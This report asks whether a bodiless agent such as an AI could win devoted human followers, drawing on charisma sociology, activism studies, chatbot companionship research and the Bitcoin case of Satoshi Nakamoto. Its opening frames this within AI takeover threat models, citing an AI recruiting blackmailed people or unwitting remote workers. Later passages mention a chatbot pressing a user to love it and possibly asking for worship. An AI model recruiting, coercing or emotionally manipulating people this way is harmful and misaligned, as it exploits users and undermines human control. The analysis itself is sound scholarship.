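# Can an agent with no physical presence build a devoted human following?

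## What a devoted following is, and what it means to have no physical presence

A devoted following is a group of people who keep giving up time, money, reputation or safety for a figure or that figure's cause. Physical presence means being where followers can see, meet or touch the figure, so a recorded voice, a text or a face on a screen does not count. Prophets, generals and party leaders have mostly gathered their followings in person, but a few people have done it unseen. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin, never appeared in public under that name, and neither did Q, the anonymous poster whose messages started the QAnon conspiracy movement in the United States. Since 2025, some AI systems, which have no bodies, have also drawn devotion.

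Whether an agent without physical presence can build such a following matters to a dispute about takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against people's will. Skeptics argue that software on the internet has too few ways of acting on the physical world to do great harm by itself, so a hostile AI would need many people to act for it. They add that winning those people over takes the kind of trust that people build by meeting face to face, which an AI cannot do.

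The technology reporter Timothy B. Lee made the first half of that case in an interview from around 2023, *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*. The essay *Memetic Judo #2*, written for people who often encounter the argument, cites the writer Karl von Wendt's reply that if an AI with human-level general ability could not change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator, since he cannot invade a country alone either.

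Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about robots on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, describe digital intelligence as something that "acts on the physical world only through human hands". Both camps can accept this description. Skeptics can find it reassuring, while worriers can read it as an account of how an AI would act, since dictators also rely on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. The two camps still disagree about which people would obey an AI and how much they would sacrifice for it.

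### From an audience to a following

Membership figures are a poor guide to devotion, because most people who sign up for something do nothing further. What members give up is a better guide. The scale below runs from the least demanding contribution to the most demanding, using one podcast listener as the example throughout.

| What a person gives | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Attention | A commuter listens to the same podcast host every morning. |
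| Stated belief | She tells a colleague that the host is right about how schools should work. |
| Money | She pays the host ten dollars a month. |
| Public advocacy | She argues for the host's ideas at a town meeting, in front of her neighbors. |
| Risk to job, family, liberty or life | She is a teacher, and she refuses to give a required test, knowing that the school may fire her. |

People who give only attention or agreement are an audience. They become a devoted following only if they keep giving money or, as many followers do instead, unpaid time.

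The drop between levels can be very large. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses complete donation and recruitment records for the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group that campaigned against mass killing in western Sudan and had 1,174,612 members in January 2010. Among those who had been members for at least 300 days, 99.76 percent never gave money through the group and 72 percent never recruited anyone. Almost 95 percent of donors gave only once, so about 140 people out of more than a million gave a second time.

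Indifference to Darfur does not explain this, since the wider campaign raised over $1 million by direct mail in a single year, while the Facebook group raised $90,776 in almost three years. However, the records cover only one platform and two kinds of act, so they would not show whether a member had marched or gone to jail for the cause.

Offline movements show a similar gap. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals come to join social movements, describes a study by Klandermans and Oegema of the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles in the 1980s. In their sample, 74 percent opposed the missiles, but 4 percent went to the large demonstration against them. To turn out, sympathizers also had to be in contact with the movement, expect the demonstration to have some effect, know others who were going, and not be kept away by illness or work.

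The top of the scale requires a distinction between cost and risk. Cost is the time, energy and money a person spends. The sociologist Doug McAdam defined risk as the legal, social, physical or financial dangers a person anticipates from taking part. Gundelach and Toubøl (2019), in *High- and Low-Risk Activism*, used his definition in a survey of the Danish movement that helped refugees in 2015. Of 2,283 respondents, 81 percent had liked or shared Facebook posts, 53 percent had collected or donated money and 30 percent had gone to demonstrations or similar events. Seven percent had given financial support to refugees living underground, and 2 percent (36 people) had hidden refugees from the authorities.

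More of these respondents had given money than had signed a petition (50 percent), so ranking actions by how much they demand does not exactly predict how many people take each one. These respondents were also keener than the Darfur page's members. They had answered a long survey about their activism, whereas many of the Darfur members had clicked a button once.

Gundelach and Toubøl also found signs that risky acts differ in kind from safe ones. The same people tended to do both, but different factors predicted each. Emotional reactions to events, social networks and personal values were associated with low-risk activity, while earlier activism and a feeling of responsibility for the refugees were associated with high-risk activity. The study is a survey, so it cannot prove causation, but it gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that an unseen figure who can excite a large audience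 can also get people to risk prison.

### Devotion and hired help

People can also act for a figure without being devoted to them. Mobilization means getting people to act together for a purpose, whether they do it out of devotion or for pay. *Micromobilization* sorts the incentives into moral ones (doing what one thinks is right), material ones (a job, a service, a T-shirt) and social ones (the company and approval of other members). Material incentives tend to explain participation in movements less well than moral and social ones do. Devotion to a leader can also rest on what the German sociologist Max Weber called charisma, authority that comes from followers recognizing someone as extraordinary.

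An AI that wanted human help would not have to inspire anyone. *Memetic Judo #2* lists the kinds of people who might cooperate with one: remote workers who do not know who employs them, people who believe the AI is on their side, people being blackmailed, and people who want to do harm anyway. Only the believers could make up a devoted following. An AI takeover might need only the others, so evidence about devotion cannot settle the whole dispute over AI without a body.

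A rough test of whether an unseen figure has devoted followers, rather than people working for wages, is whether they would carry on if the money stopped. The test is hard to apply when followers own something that gains value as the cause succeeds, as Bitcoin's holders do, because they may be believers, investors or both, and may not know which themselves.

### Building a following and keeping one

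Recruiting people and keeping them are separate tasks, and people often stay for different reasons than they joined. *Micromobilization* cites a study by Hirsch of a community organization in Chicago, where people joined mainly out of material self-interest and ties formed inside the group then helped to keep them. The Save Darfur Cause started quickly, gaining more than a fifth of its eventual members in two months, but activity per member then fell.

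An absent leader might be able to build a following or keep one, but not both. A commander who wins his fighters' loyalty in person and then goes into hiding is evidence about keeping a following, but he is very little evidence about whether a stranger at a keyboard could have built it.

According to the textbook chapter, impersonal appeals such as direct mail can bring in a donation, but drawing people in deeper takes face-to-face contact. That contact need not be with the leader. McAdam studied Freedom Summer, the 1964 project in which about a thousand northern volunteers, most of them students, went to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. He compared the volunteers with people who were accepted but never went. The two groups differed little in ideology, and the best predictor of going was how closely an applicant was tied to other applicants. A figure whom nobody ever sees might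 therefore still benefit from face-to-face contact if the followers meet one another.

### Language models, personas and AI agents

In this report's question, "agent" is used broadly to mean anyone or anything that acts. The word has a narrower meaning in AI, which is easier to explain by starting with the underlying software.

A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in a passage by training on a very large amount of text. Because that text contains many kinds of speakers, the model can continue a conversation in the voice of many characters. Developers then train it further to play one of them, a helpful assistant, and connect it to a chat window. The result is a chatbot, and the character it plays is its persona.

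The persona is less fixed than it looks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models, small by current standards, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. In all three, this activity varied most between roles along one line, from roles like the trained assistant to fantastical characters. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end, the model took on other identities more readily. When they pushed it further, the model often spoke in a mystical, theatrical way.

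Some ordinary conversations moved the models in the same direction without any such intervention. The models drifted when users showed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, but stayed in their usual role when users asked for help with coding. Two people who use the same model can therefore be talking to quite different characters, and a person devoted to "an AI" may be devoted to one persona and care little for the software that produces it.

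An AI agent, in the narrower sense, acts as well as talks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and affect its surroundings, for example by taking actions on the web or handing tasks to other agents. This matters for recruitment because people usually start the conversation with a chatbot, while an agent with a social media account could seek people out.

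### Three kinds of absence

A living leader who stays hidden from followers still has a body. Such a leader can travel, sign contracts, hand over cash, remember old friends and be arrested. Followers can picture this person, hope to meet them one day, and believe that their leader faces some of the same dangers they do.

A leader who is dead, or who perhaps never existed, can do none of this. Any new words must come from intermediaries, the people who interpret, spread or carry out what an absent figure says. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a leader is in hiding or dead. Mullah Omar, the founder of the Taliban, died in hiding, and his movement went on issuing messages in his name.

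An AI system is absent in a different way because it never had a body. Unlike a dead leader, it can answer, but it does not control the terms of its continued existence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, observes that the company running the service controls access, memory and the model's behavior. An AI's character can therefore be rewritten overnight, which nobody can do to a hidden human. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) likewise notes that an update can change a companion's personality and that a whole platform can close.

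People who follow a hidden human generally believe that somebody is there, but chatbot users can become attached without believing this. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarizes work by Smith, Bradbury and Karney, who use the term "dual consciousness" for the ability to know that a chatbot cannot truly care and still feel connected to it.

For these reasons, the record of hidden human leaders applies only partly to AI. If people have risked money or liberty for someone they knew only through text, then followers do not strictly need to see their leader, whether that leader is a human or an AI. But the record does not show whether they would have taken the same risks for a leader they knew was not human. Hidden leaders also had human help within reach, and some had won their first followers in person.

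The comparison with hidden leaders can also mislead by understating how much contact a chatbot has with its users. Most followers of a hidden leader have a parasocial relationship at best, meaning they feel a bond with a figure who does not know them. A chatbot replies to each user privately, at any hour, and often remembers what that user told it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companion apps alone have tens of millions of users, far more people than a leader in hiding could correspond with. But because these conversations are private, each user may become attached to a slightly different persona and have no other followers to meet or common cause to join.

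## What sociology says devotion to a leader requires

Sociologists have studied devotion for more than a century, mostly devotion to leaders whom followers could see. Many start from Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, which distinguishes three reasons people accept someone's right to command them. They obey a hereditary king out of respect for tradition, a tax inspector because the law gives inspectors certain powers, and a prophet because they believe this particular person is extraordinary. Weber called the prophet's kind of authority charismatic, and thought war heroes, shamans and demagogues could have it too.

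### Charisma depends on the people who recognize it

Weber called charisma "a certain quality of an individual personality", but he defined it by whether others treat the person as having exceptional or even supernatural powers. What mattered to his analysis was that others believed in the powers, not whether they were real, so a fraud who convinces thousands has a great deal of charisma in his sense. In everyday speech, charisma instead means a kind of personal magnetism, which a figure who never appears would seem unable to have.

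Leaders have to keep earning this recognition. Weber wrote that a prophet must work miracles and a warlord must win battles, and that their authority tends to vanish if they go too long without success or if their followers stop benefiting. One of his examples was the emperor of China, who had to do public penance after floods, droughts or defeats, because these suggested that heaven had withdrawn its favor.

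Some proofs of this kind can reach people who have never met the leader. They can hear about a victory, or compare a written prophecy with events. However, Weber's typical charismatic group was a band of disciples who lived alongside their leader on gifts or plunder, so his account is a weaker guide to followers who know their leader only through reports.

Weber's account of charisma is a better guide to what happens once a leader has gone. He thought that pure charisma exists only while a movement is starting. Disciples come to want steady incomes and secure positions, and eventually the leader dies. The group may then look for a successor by signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do when they search for a new Dalai Lama, or accept someone the leader named, or turn to the leader's family. Charisma can also pass to an office. Catholics accept the sacraments from a dull priest because his ordination,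 rather than his personality, gives him the power to perform them. Weber called this process routinization. It lets an absent figure's movement carry on, since officeholders can command obedience in the figure's name.

It is less clear how often charisma ends this way. In a literature review in *Charismatic Entrainment*, Wieser, Luedicke and Hemetsberger (2021) found very few management studies in which routine had eroded a leader's charisma. They also note that success can destroy charisma by making leaders so grandiose that followers turn from them.

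In *Charisma disenchanted*, David Norman Smith (2013) argues that charisma is a collective representation, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for an idea that a group shares and treats as binding. On this reading, which locates charisma less in the leader than most readers of Weber do, charisma is a status, like sainthood, and leaders depend on a public whose loyalty they can never take for granted. Smith uses textual evidence to argue about what Weber meant and what follows for democracy, and does not test whether a group could elevate someone it had never seen. If he is right, a group could in principle do this, because it can share an idea about a man in hiding, a dead woman or a software character, though its members would still have to come to share that idea and care about it.

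Wieser and her co-authors studied how Heinrich Staudinger, the head of an Austrian shoe company called Waldviertler, gained charisma. Staudinger had borrowed money from friends and customers instead of banks, and he defied the financial regulator that ordered him to stop. The researchers collected material on Staudinger, his customers and the media coverage over four and a half years. They interpreted it with a theory by the sociologist Stephen Turner, who holds that leaders gain charisma by changing how followers see risk. In his account, the leader describes a danger in the existing order, does something that looks reckless, and gets away with it. Followers then conclude that they have been overestimating the danger of acting.

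Wieser and colleagues found that both supporters and critics helped Staudinger produce his charisma. He offered a polarized picture of the world and took personal risks, while supporters praised and defended him in public. Each attack from critics gave him another chance to prove himself. Much of this happened through social media and the press, so a leader may not need to meet most of the people who help produce his charisma.

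Staudinger's risk-taking is harder for an unseen figure to copy. Customers could watch him defy the authorities, but followers cannot easily tell what a hidden person is risking, and a chatbot has no savings or liberty to lose. The study also covers only one man, whom customers could meet, and its concept of a charismatic brand leader explicitly excludes personas that marketers invent.

### The case for bodies

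The strongest argument that devotion needs people to be in the same place comes from the American sociologist Randall Collins. He looks at encounters that last seconds or minutes, and asks why some of them leave people feeling that they belong together while others fall flat. Borrowing a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, he calls such an encounter an interaction ritual, whether it is a church service or a chat at a bus stop. Collins (2020), in *Social distancing as a critical test of the micro-sociology of solidarity*, lists four ingredients, which a political rally can illustrate:

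1. Co-presence: people are close enough to see, hear and sense one another. The crowd fills a square.
2. Mutual focus of attention: they attend to the same thing and know that the others are doing so too. Everyone watches the stage and can see everyone else watching it.
3. Shared mood: they feel the same emotion, such as anger at the government.
4. Rhythmic entrainment: their voices or bodies fall into a common rhythm, as when the crowd chants.

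In an earlier version of the theory, Collins also listed a barrier to outsiders, meaning some way of knowing who is taking part, such as a ticket, a closed door or a password. In that version, he treated the common rhythm as a product of the other ingredients.

The ingredients strengthen one another. People who pay attention to each other start to feel the same emotion, which holds their attention, and as attention and emotion grow, they move and speak more in sync. The process can also stall, as when three people start clapping but stop because nobody joins in, leaving the speaker worse off than before. Collins thinks an encounter has to pass a threshold before it has lasting effects.

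When it does, he expects four outcomes. People feel that they are members of a group. They gain what he calls emotional energy, a confidence and readiness to act that Durkheim had used to explain how people manage heroic efforts. They attach the feeling to symbols, such as a flag, a slogan or a leader who stood at the center of an enthusiastic crowd. And they adopt a morality that treats disrespect for those symbols as the worst offense. A marcher shows all four if she goes home from the rally ready to knock on a hundred doors and furious at anyone who mocks the badge on her coat.

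These effects wear off unless people repeat the ritual, which is why so many religious groups meet weekly. Collins guessed from patterns of religious conversion that beliefs decline drastically after people go one to two years without taking part.

Collins regards shared focus and shared mood as the decisive ingredients, and in his theory bodies matter because they make both easier to achieve. A glance shows one person what another is looking at and lets both know they have noticed. Faces and voices carry emotion, and shouting along with others makes a person angrier or happier. Sports fans pay for seats with a worse view than their televisions give them because they want to be in the crowd.

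The COVID-19 pandemic let Collins see what happened when people lost these things. He combined his own observations on streets and in parks in California with interviews and news reports from the first months. At first, to his surprise, strangers became friendlier. Before the pandemic, fewer than a fifth of his encounters with people on the street included a greeting, but in early April 2020 almost everyone who stepped aside to keep their distance waved or called out, mostly from behind masks. Collins attributes this friendliness to the common threat. The greetings fell sharply in the third month.

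Screens were a poor replacement for meetings. On a typical day, at least 30 percent of pupils did not log in to online classes, and half of surveyed students did not feel motivated to finish their assignments. A court administrator told Collins that online sessions of about ten people had been good for morale, but that it was hard to get a discussion going in larger ones. He had seen something similar years earlier, when a snowstorm forced the board of a professional association to meet by conference call. Members were silent when they heard that it had won a large grant, and 18 of the 20 later said they disliked the call.

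Collins concluded that people can generate solidarity remotely, but in a diluted form. He also found that people can maintain an existing network at a distance more easily than they can form significant new ties, which matters a great deal for a leader starting from nothing.

The evidence is uneven. Collins was testing his own theory, much of his material is anecdotal, and a bored pupil in April 2020 might have been suffering from fear or a crowded apartment as much as from the lack of classmates. He also thinks technology might supply what is missing. When the authorities barred fans from a Tunisian soccer match in 2013, an app let them tap their phones to play recorded cheers through loudspeakers in the stadium, and more taps made the cheers louder. The fans were enthusiastic, and Collins thinks the app worked because they could hear the effect of what they were doing together.

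None of his ingredients requires the leader to be present. A congregation can focus on a book, and a crowd can chant the name of an exile. The theory therefore implies that a figure whose followers never gather will have serious trouble, while an unseen figure whose followers do gather will have much less.

### Solidarity and attachment at a distance

Some researchers think Collins overrates bodily presence even with this concession. *Beyond Bodily Co-Presence* (2025), by Mizrahi-Werner and colleagues, tested his theory on World of Warcraft, an online game in which players form teams to fight monsters. The researchers interviewed six players over two months and observed them on video as they played. They found rituals with intense collective excitement and all four of Collins's outcomes, which lasted for weeks. They argue that sociologists should emphasize bodily co-presence less when studying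 life online.

Six players are too few to show how common such experiences are, and feeling close to teammates takes much less devotion than risking a job for a leader. But Collins expects online rituals to be weak, so even a few strong ones count against a strict version of his theory. They may fit a looser version, because teammates in a game act on the same target at the same time and quickly see what the others have done, much as the Tunisian fans could hear their own cheering.

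Political movements bring people together both in person and online. In *Mediated Interaction Rituals*, van Haperen, Uitermark and van der Zeeuw (2020) used image recognition to sort a million Instagram posts with the Black Lives Matter hashtag. Posts showing people gathered in person were concentrated in cities where confrontations took place or activists affirmed their shared identity. Memes and selfies came from a wider range of places, including some with no activist scene. So posting online lets far more people take part, but the posts don't show how much those people would give up for the movement.

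A leader can acquire charisma online as well. Ken Ham runs a Christian organization in the United States that teaches that God created the world as Genesis describes. Tee (2019), in *Creating Charisma Online*, studied his online presence and found a community forming there around his claims to authority. She suggests that some of his online charisma carries over to his organization's two attractions, the Creation Museum and the Ark Encounter. Devotion would then spread from the internet to physical places, the reverse of the order Collins would lead us to expect. Ham is an imperfect test, though, because he also speaks in person and his admirers can visit the attractions together.

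People became attached to broadcasters long before the internet. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in a 1956 essay, *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*. They described how television hosts look into the camera, speak as if to one person and leave pauses for the viewer's imagined reply. Over many evenings, viewers come to feel that they know the host. Their most extreme example was a radio program called *The Lonesome Gal*, in which an unseen woman talked to each listener as if he were her lover. She received thousands of letters proposing marriage.

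So a voice without a face can produce strong feelings in many people. The letters are weaker evidence of devotion than of strong feelings, since sending a proposal took little effort or money, and the listeners had no cause to serve and no reason to meet one another. Horton and Wohl also thought a lack of give-and-take defined these relationships, because the audience could do little except listen or switch off. A chatbot removes part of that limit because it can answer.

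The strongest examples of devotion to an unseen being come from religion. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann spent years with evangelical churches in the United States, and in *When God Talks Back* (2012) she described how members learn to treat God as someone they can talk to. Some poured God a cup of coffee and sat down to talk. Members also learned from one another which of their passing thoughts to treat as God's and which as their own.

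Luhrmann and her colleagues randomly assigned Christians to either half an hour of imaginative prayer a day or recorded lectures on the Gospels. After a month, the prayer group reported more vivid mental images and more unusual sensory experiences, such as hearing a voice when nobody was there. Luhrmann concludes that belief alone does not make people feel the presence of an invisible being, and that they need practice to feel it.

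A leader's physical absence is therefore an obstacle that followers can overcome with effort, and those in Luhrmann's churches had plenty of help. Most believers inherit their religion from families and congregations that have refined the training over centuries. Their example shows that people will make enormous sacrifices for someone they cannot see, but it is weaker evidence that a new unseen figure could win such sacrifices from strangers.

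### Recruitment through friends

*Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), by John Lofland and Rodney Stark, describes a small group in the San Francisco area that was trying to win converts to a new religion in the early 1960s. The group belonged to what became the Unification Church, whose founder, Sun Myung Moon, lived in Korea and did not visit the United States until 1965. His early American converts therefore accepted a messiah they had never met, on the word of a missionary named Young Oon Kim and of one another.

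Lofland and Stark separated verbal converts, who professed the beliefs, from total converts, who also acted on them, much like the difference between an audience and a devoted following. They proposed seven conditions for total conversion. Some concerned the person's earlier life, such as lasting strain and a habit of seeking religious answers. The others concerned contact with the group: an emotional bond with at least one member, weak ties to outsiders who might object, and intensive daily interaction, which turned verbal converts into total converts.

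Stark later recalled in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that Kim's lectures, press releases and radio spots had attracted nobody. Her first converts were a circle of friends and neighbors she got to know while lodging with one of them. This was a single tiny group, and later researchers have doubted parts of the model. But when David Snow and Cynthia Phillips checked it against a Buddhist movement in 1980, they found that emotional bonds with members and intensive interaction were the two essential conditions.

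Doug McAdam's study of the Freedom Summer volunteers in Mississippi extends the point to physical danger. In June 1964, as the project was starting, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three civil rights workers. The application form had asked whom applicants wanted to keep informed about the summer, so McAdam had a record of friendships from before anyone left. The 720 people who went had named more than twice as many fellow volunteers as the 239 who withdrew.

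When McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the data in 1993, they stressed that people belong to several social circles at once, so a parent's objections can cancel out a classmate's encouragement. In Gundelach and Toubøl's Danish survey, social networks helped predict safe activity rather than risky activity. Ties to other participants are probably a common route into risky action, but not the only one.

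These ties are likely to matter more than meeting the leader. A large movement has too many members for its leader to know, so even a leader who appears in public every day is a stranger to most of them. A friend can vouch for the cause to someone who already trusts her, offer a ride to the demonstration, and notice if that person doesn't come. Leaving is also harder when it means losing one's friends. An absent leader can do almost none of this directly, and neither can a president or a pope, but all of them can benefit when followers do it for one another.

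### Whether a chatbot can be charismatic

In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Morgan Shipley (2026), a scholar of religion at Michigan State University, argues that AI already resembles a charismatic religious leader. He starts from Weber's point that charisma derives from what followers believe. Chatbots reply almost instantly, adapt to each user's circumstances and recall earlier requests. They will also tell people what their suffering means, though there may be no correct answer. Over time, some users come to see the system as a uniquely perceptive guide. One of his examples is GitaGPT, a service that uses avatars of the Hindu god Krishna to give personal advice based on the Bhagavad Gita.

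Shipley concedes that AI has no shared creed or congregation, and that most users do not see their use of it as religious. A charismatic leader usually gathers a group of people who together recognize the leader's authority, but Shipley suggests that AI becomes charismatic "one person at a time".

This concession matters a great deal to whether a chatbot can build a following. If Smith is right that charisma is an idea a group shares, then a chatbot that a million people each admire privately does not yet have charisma. Its admirers also lack most of what Collins, Lofland and Stark thought turns agreement into sacrifice, because each of them talks to it alone. Shipley's account fits a personal adviser better than the head of a movement. That could change if users found one another, as some people who spread Spiralism, a loose set of AI-inspired spiritual ideas, have done.

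Barisione (2026), in *Charismatic machines*, suggests that AI might have an advantage over human gurus because people mistakenly see it as both humanlike and superhuman. It can therefore seem both to understand them and to be free of ordinary human error. He considers this authority unstable, because users also blame AI systems when they suspect bias or manipulation. Weber similarly held that prophets lose their authority when their miracles stop.

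Others doubt that a chatbot leads anyone at all. Bucar (2026) argues in *Can an AI pastor be a true spiritual guide?* that good spiritual guides help people grow, welcome disagreement and answer to something beyond themselves, such as a tradition or a community. She thinks a chatbot does none of this because it tells users what they want to hear, and compares it to a mirror. The anthropologist Beth Singler similarly notes in TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* that chatbots can use religious language fluently whenever a user steers them toward it.

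Bucar's main example is Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI. Winters alleges that ChatGPT reassured him about worsening symptoms for about six weeks, until he went to the hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. He says it also told him that pushing through a dizzy spell was a form of worship. OpenAI replies that its terms of service rule out medical diagnosis. If the allegations are true, a program that mostly reflects its user can still lead him to accept grave danger. But a devoted follower would have risked his life for the chatbot or for some purpose of its own, and Winters was not doing that.

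An agent that mirrors its users also makes no demands of them. A blogger in Patheos' *ChatGPT To Me* describes the appeal of an intimacy in which nobody reproaches her for staying away for weeks. However, when the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty nineteenth-century American communes in *Commitment and Community* (1972), she found that those that lasted had more often required members to give things up. People who were already committed may have been willing to give up more, but the finding suggests that a figure who never asks for anything will struggle to turn users into followers.

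However, an AI doesn't need a body to ask for devotion. The Conversation's *Gods in the machine* recalls that the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine tried to persuade a user to fall in love with it, and warns that future systems might ask people to worship them. Developers can change how much a chatbot flatters and demands by changing its training and instructions.

People might still refuse to follow such an agent. ZME Science's *Millions of users are turning to AI Jesus for guidance* reports research in which people felt less committed to their religion after seeing an automated service, even in Japan, where the public is more open to robot preachers. The robots had bodies, so a missing body cannot explain the effect. More likely, worshippers want a preacher who believes the sermon and has given something up for it. Justin Lester, a California pastor whose chatbot imitates him and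 counsels hundreds of people, came to a similar view when he tried to write a sermon with AI. "It had no Pentecost. No body. No spirit," he told the New York Times, in a remark that Bucar quotes.

### Four predictions

These theories lead to different expectations about unseen figures, and historical cases can count for or against them. The cases cannot show how often such figures succeed, because those who attracted nobody left little record. But they can contradict a claim that an unseen figure never gains a devoted following, or that gaining one requires a particular condition.

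1. Followers who never gather in person will give attention, opinions and small sums, but will rarely accept serious risks. This is the strict reading of Collins. People who met only online and still put their jobs or liberty in danger for the figure would count against it.
2. An unseen figure will keep followers only while they continue to see proof of something extraordinary, or if intermediaries take over the figure's authority. This follows from Weber. It would be wrong about a following that stayed active through long silence or repeated failure with nobody interpreting the figure's words.
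3. Within a following, people with close ties to other followers will give more than people whose only strong tie is to the figure. The studies of conversion and of Freedom Summer point this way. For AI, it means that users who are each attached to a private persona will seldom act together until they find one another.
4. Leaders who won their first followers in person will get greater sacrifices from them after disappearing than figures who were unseen from the start. Collins's observation that remote contact maintains ties better than it creates them suggests this, and a figure who began as an anonymous stranger and drew equal sacrifices would contradict it.

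## Satoshi Nakamoto, the unseen founder of Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank or company in charge. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in 2008, released working software in January 2009, worked with volunteers by email and on a forum, and withdrew in 2011. Nobody has shown that any contributor knowingly met or spoke to Satoshi, so the case tests whether a stranger who starts with no helpers can win committed ones online.

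Satoshi may not have been a single person. After weeks of evidence on the question, the English judge James Mellor wrote in *COPA v Wright Judgment* (2024) that several people had likely contributed to Bitcoin, perhaps around one central individual.

### Work that strangers could check

Anyone can copy a digital file, so a digital currency needs some way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this by keeping the accounts. Nakamoto's 2008 paper, *Bitcoin*, proposed that a network of computers could do it instead. Each coin owner has a private key, which is a secret number for signing payments, and a public key that lets others check the signature. Computers on the network collect payments into blocks and race to solve a puzzle that takes a huge number of guesses. The winner adds its block to a shared chain and earns new coins. Nakamoto took this method, called proof-of-work,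 from Hashcash, a system by the British computer scientist Adam Back.

To change an old payment, a cheat would have to redo the computing work for the block containing it and every later block, and overtake the rest of the network. Nakamoto calculated in the paper that someone with a tenth of the computing power would have less than one chance in a thousand of reversing a payment once five more blocks had followed it. Readers could check the calculation without knowing anything about Nakamoto.

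Satoshi approached people who could check the work. According to the chronology both sides accepted in Mellor's court, Satoshi emailed Back in August 2008 to verify a reference, and Back pointed out related work by another cryptographer, Wei Dai. Satoshi then announced the paper to a cryptography mailing list, some of whose readers had wanted digital cash for years. The message, Nakamoto's *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008), described a system "fully peer-to-peer, with no trusted third party".

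The software followed on January 8, 2009, along with its source code, which let programmers see what it would do. The first block contained a newspaper headline from January 3 about a bank bailout, so Satoshi could not have started the chain earlier and quietly built up a hoard. Satoshi still needed other people to run the software, because a network with one member is useless. A few hours after announcing the release, Satoshi told the programmer Hal Finney about it in an email later published by CoinDesk. Finney tried the program, and days later Satoshi sent him ten bitcoins in the first transfer. Martti Malmi, a Finnish student, helped write answers to common questions and set up a forum. Mike Hearn, a software engineer, wrote in April 2009 to ask how Bitcoin would work in the future, and corresponded with Satoshi for two years.

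People usually get to know a stranger partly to find out whether he is competent and honest. Bitcoin's working program was strong evidence that Satoshi was competent, and its design made Satoshi's honesty less important. If Satoshi had tried to create extra coins, other people's computers would have rejected the block. In emails quoted in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *P2P Research List Emails*, Satoshi argued that proof-of-work removed the need for reputation. Earlier digital cash had failed when the company running it closed, but Bitcoin had no central server. The program would have been just as convincing if a committee or a machine had written it.

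Most people cannot read code, so later users could not check Satoshi's work themselves and had to trust those who could. Even programmers sometimes took Satoshi's word. In August 2010, someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, and users installed corrected software from Satoshi within hours. They had little time to study it, and presumably relied on Satoshi's year and a half of good work and conduct. They had been able to get to know Satoshi by text because they could check the earlier work.

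### What followers did after Satoshi left

In April 2011, Satoshi told Hearn that he had moved on to other things, and passed the role of lead developer to the American programmer Gavin Andresen. Satoshi also gave Andresen the key for sending warnings to everyone running the software. Weber thought naming a successor was one way charisma becomes routine, but Andresen inherited little power to command, because developers debated changes in public and each user chose which version to run.

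The volunteers kept working, though companies and nonprofits later paid some of them. They also began to meet in person, first at a Bitcoin conference in New York in August 2011, four months after the handover. About 25,000 people attended a conference in Miami in 2022. Bitcoin is therefore better evidence that a movement can start without its members meeting than that it can last that way, because the contributors of 2009 and 2010 worked together almost entirely online.

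Some followers treat Satoshi much as other movements treat their founders. Budapest has a statue of Satoshi with a polished face that reflects visitors, and Bitcoin's smallest unit is called a satoshi. Blockworks' *Living history* describes enthusiasts who still collect Satoshi's correspondence and expect their compendiums never to be complete.

All this takes time and money, but rarely courage. When Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who says he is Satoshi, sued over Bitcoin, he named fourteen individual developers, most of whom had to defend themselves in court. They had accepted the work, but they had not volunteered to risk being sued on Satoshi's behalf.

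### The block-size dispute

The longest argument among Bitcoin's followers was about how many payments each block should hold. In 2010, Satoshi capped blocks at one megabyte, which allowed only a few payments a second worldwide. That October, Satoshi wrote on the forum that developers could raise the cap later, and sketched the code to do it.

By 2015, blocks were filling up. Andresen and Hearn released a rival version of the software, Bitcoin XT, with a cap of eight megabytes. Their supporters could cite the forum post and the full title of the 2008 paper, which calls Bitcoin an "electronic cash system" and so implies that people should be able to buy things with it cheaply. Opponents replied that bigger blocks would make it expensive to run a computer that checks the whole chain, and that ordinary users would end up trusting companies to do it for them. They could cite the abstract of the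 same paper, where Nakamoto warns that the main benefits disappear if people still need a trusted third party.

That August, a message condemning Bitcoin XT arrived from an email address that Satoshi had once used. It had no cryptographic signature, and someone had broken into another of Satoshi's accounts a year earlier, so readers could not tell whether Satoshi had written it. The argument continued, and in 2017 supporters of bigger blocks split off with their own currency, Bitcoin Cash. That currency split a year later, and Wright's side called its coin Bitcoin Satoshi Vision.

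Most holders stayed with the original chain. In December 2026, one of its coins cost about $47,000, while a Bitcoin Cash coin cost $184. So the majority rejected the proposal of the man Satoshi had chosen, even though Satoshi had explained in a post how to do something similar. Both camps quoted Satoshi to support positions they already held, much as American lawyers quote the framers of the Constitution. Satoshi had prestige among them but could not have ordered them to do anything.

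### Devotion, investment or a cause

Financial interest is an obvious alternative explanation for the loyalty of Bitcoin's followers, since holders who praise Satoshi are also promoting their own investment.

The early years are more informative, because the coins were worth almost nothing. Malmi sold 5,050 of them for about five dollars in October 2009. Ordinary pay cannot explain his work, although the hope of a fortune might have motivated some people. Within days of the launch, as an amusing thought experiment, Finney calculated that each coin would be worth about $10 million if Bitcoin became the world's main payment system.

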